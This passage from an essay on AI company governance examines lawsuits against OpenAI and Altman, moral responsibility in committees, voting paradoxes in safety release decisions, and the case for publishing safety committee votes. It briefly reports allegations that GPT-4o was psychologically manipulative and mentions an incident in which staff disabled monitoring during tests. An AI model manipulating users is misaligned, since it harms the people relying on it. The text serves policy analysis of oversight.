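Other plaintiffs have named an individual. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, lists Altman as a defendant alongside several OpenAI companies. Families and users also named him in seven suits they filed in California in November 2025. They claim that OpenAI knowingly released its model GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Altman's fame makes him an attractive defendant, but he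 can also approve a release by himself, so a plaintiff who sues him doesn't have to work out which committee members voted for it.

The California case could still expose directors to liability indirectly. *Caremark* began when stockholders tried to recover from directors what their company had paid the government. If OpenAI loses, its investors will have a similar loss, and a court's findings about ignored warnings would help them prove their claim.

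### The problem of many hands

A person can be morally responsible for harm without being legally liable for it. In 1980, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to an organisation's decision, and in such different ways, that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

The Hugging Face attack fits his description. Some employees designed the test environment, others disabled the monitoring or never switched it on, and others let the tests continue in June and resumed them in July. Above them, managers set the schedule, and a committee was meant to oversee safety in development. Each can point to someone who knew more or had more authority.

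Thompson argued for judging people individually, by asking what each one contributed to the decision and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Ignorance is not always an excuse, since some people have a duty to find out, and finding out is most of an overseer's job. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top even for things that person could not have known or prevented. He also rejected blaming the whole group equally, because that treats the employee who raised the alarm like the manager who ignored it.

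Voting also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If five members vote 5–0 to release a dangerous model, each can truthfully say that changing their own vote would not have changed the outcome. None of the three in the majority could say this after a 3–2 vote, yet it would be strange if members became less responsible as more of them made the same mistake.

Under a better test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed, a person's act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to cause the harm. Any three of the five votes were enough to approve the release. Every vote in a set of three was necessary to that set, so all five members helped to cause the release. Going along with a majority that had already formed is not an excuse under this test.

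Thompson returned to the subject in 2014 and put more weight on design. When an organisation fails repeatedly, making someone responsible for finding and fixing the faults in its procedures may be more useful than looking for the person behind each failure. At OpenAI, that responsibility would naturally fall to the SSC. Even if its members never heard about the June warning, they would have to explain why no procedure required anyone to tell them.

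### When a group's reasons contradict its decision

Some collective decisions are hard to attribute to anyone, even when every vote is public. Christian List and Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose three committee members must judge whether a model's tests are sound and whether its safeguards are adequate, and the rules allow a release only if both are true.

| Member | Are the tests sound? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Release the model? |
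|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee's votes are inconsistent, even though each member's are consistent. The committee finds the tests sound, finds the safeguards adequate, and rejects the release, each by two votes to one. If managers ask what they need to fix, it has no answer that a majority of its members would support.

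The committee could avoid the contradiction by voting only on whether to release the model, and the release would then be blocked. Or it could vote on the two questions and let the answers decide, in which case the model would be released even though two of the three members think it shouldn't be. In a case like this, whoever chooses the voting procedure also determines whether the model is released.

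List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always produce consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent combination of opinions, gives all members equal weight and treats every question in the same way. The most practical way around this is to stop treating the questions alike and decide in advance whether the reasons or the conclusion take priority.

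The choice affects safety. The table shows the chance that the committee releases the model if each of the three members answers each question correctly 70% of the time, independently of every other answer.

| The truth about the model | Voting on each question | Voting only on release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests sound and safeguards adequate | 61% | 49% |
| One of the two is lacking | 17% | 11% |
| Both are lacking | 5% | 2% |

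Voting only on the release lets through fewer faulty models, because a member who finds either fault votes no, and the votes against add up even when members disagree about what is wrong. But it also blocks about half of the sound models. The two methods give different results for 13% of the models that meet both conditions and for about 6% of those that fail one.

The cautious method looks better for a release that nobody can reverse. The committee should still vote on each question and record the answers, but those answers should not decide whether the release goes ahead. Managers would then know that one member doubts the tests and another doubts the safeguards, and could work on both.

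The dilemma also makes blame harder to assign. Suppose the committee bases its decision on its answers to the two questions and releases the model, which then causes harm because the safeguards were inadequate. B saw that fault and would have refused the release. C would also have refused, but for the wrong reason. Only A thought the release was justified, and A couldn't have approved it alone.

Pettit concludes that people should sometimes hold the group itself responsible, because otherwise some responsibility would fall on nobody. This supports suing OpenAI as an organisation, as California has done. The objection is that an organisation feels no guilt and passes its penalties on to investors, staff or charitable programmes. Pettit's argument also seems to excuse the members too easily. They agreed to a procedure that could lead to the release of a model most of them opposed, and they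 can answer for that choice, provided somebody recorded how they made it.

### What a committee could put on record

The simplest record is a list of how each member voted. Other powerful committees publish one, including the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee, which Ben Bernanke, now an Anthropic trustee, used to chair. With such a list, members who voted with the majority can't claim they were outvoted. But in the example of A, B and C, it would show only that B and C opposed the release, not that they had different reasons.

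Written reasons fill that gap if the committee answers each question separately. A single agreed statement may not, because members who want to appear united will look for wording vague enough for everyone to sign. A committee that gives reasons also has to choose a standard. OpenAI's SSC apparently had no written standard when it cleared GPT-6 Astra, and it would have had to state what it considered good enough to explain that decision.

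A signed dissent is most valuable when the majority turns out to be wrong, because those who voted with the majority can then hardly argue that nobody could have known. But committees that always agree produce no dissents, and they need outside scrutiny most.

Committees could instead show their minutes to a regulator but not to the public. Bank examiners in the United States routinely read board minutes. Keeping the minutes confidential protects trade secrets and details that attackers could use, and an official who reads them every quarter may notice a warning sign before an accident happens. California tried to reconstruct events at OpenAI by subpoena, months after the attack, and complains that it received very little. But the method depends entirely on the regulator. An agency without technical staff may file the minutes unread, and the public won't know.

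California is better placed than most. Its agreement with OpenAI provides for regular meetings and lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, as Not For Private Gain notes. Adding a right to see the SSC's minutes would be a small change.

The remedies work best together. A committee could record each member's answer to each question, send the record to a regulator immediately, and publish a version without the sensitive details months later.

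#### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee publishes no votes, minutes, reasons or dissents. Its two known delays became public only in court, and its current membership is uncertain. Not For Private Gain has asked for the document that defines the committee's authority and asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

On the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations that study AI systems, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on what the assessors may publish and how to settle disputes. The public could learn a good deal about the models and the monitoring from the assessors' reports, but is unlikely to learn how the members of the SSC voted.

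Anthropic's trust publishes even less about its decisions. The company announces new trustees, and in its notice about Bernanke's appointment it called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Neither the company nor the trust has published an example of the trust acting as a check, such as advice that management rejected. The trust has no duty to make public filings, as loops observed. Now that Anthropic is listed, it must tell investors when a new director joins, so the public learns the result of the trustees' most important votes, but not how each trustee voted.

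Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that contain far more reasoning about danger than anything OpenAI's committee has released, but they give the company's reasons rather than the trustees'. If the trustees ever have to approve a report that relies on comparison with rivals, Anthropic could easily add a sentence recording how each trustee voted.

### Would members behave worse in public?

The usual objection to publishing votes and reasons is that members will start to speak and vote with the public in mind. Some will keep quiet about half-formed doubts for fear of seeing them in a newspaper. Others will make speeches, or vote against a release they expect to go ahead anyway, because a lone dissenter looks wise after a disaster and loses little if nothing goes wrong.

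In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and that the public would be able to read them after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to disagree with the chair's proposals during meetings.

The same change also did some good. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used computers to analyse what members discussed before and after it. Newer members, who had the most reputation to build, covered more topics and referred to more data afterwards, apparently because they prepared better. They also became more inclined to follow the others, but the researchers thought the better preparation mattered more.

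Both effects are uncertain for a safety committee because it differs from the Federal Reserve. It may have only four or five members, which makes it harder for each to avoid responsibility, and they depend on the company for information. But the Federal Reserve's experience concerns transcripts, which expose every remark. A committee could publish final votes and short reasons while keeping its discussion private. Members could then raise a doubt and drop it after hearing the answer, without embarrassment.

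A board member who fears blame for a disaster will ask for another test, which may well be worth the delay if nobody can undo the release. The risk is greater when the member keeps making requests that protect them without improving the decision. Requiring dissenters to write down what evidence would change their minds would discourage such requests and give managers a definite task.

Lawyers worry instead that written reasons will help plaintiffs. The danger is small for a careful committee, because directors are rarely liable for a decision they considered properly, and a written record is the best proof that they did. The directors of Blue Bell and Boeing got into legal trouble partly because their minutes contained so little about safety that judges could infer they had hardly discussed it.
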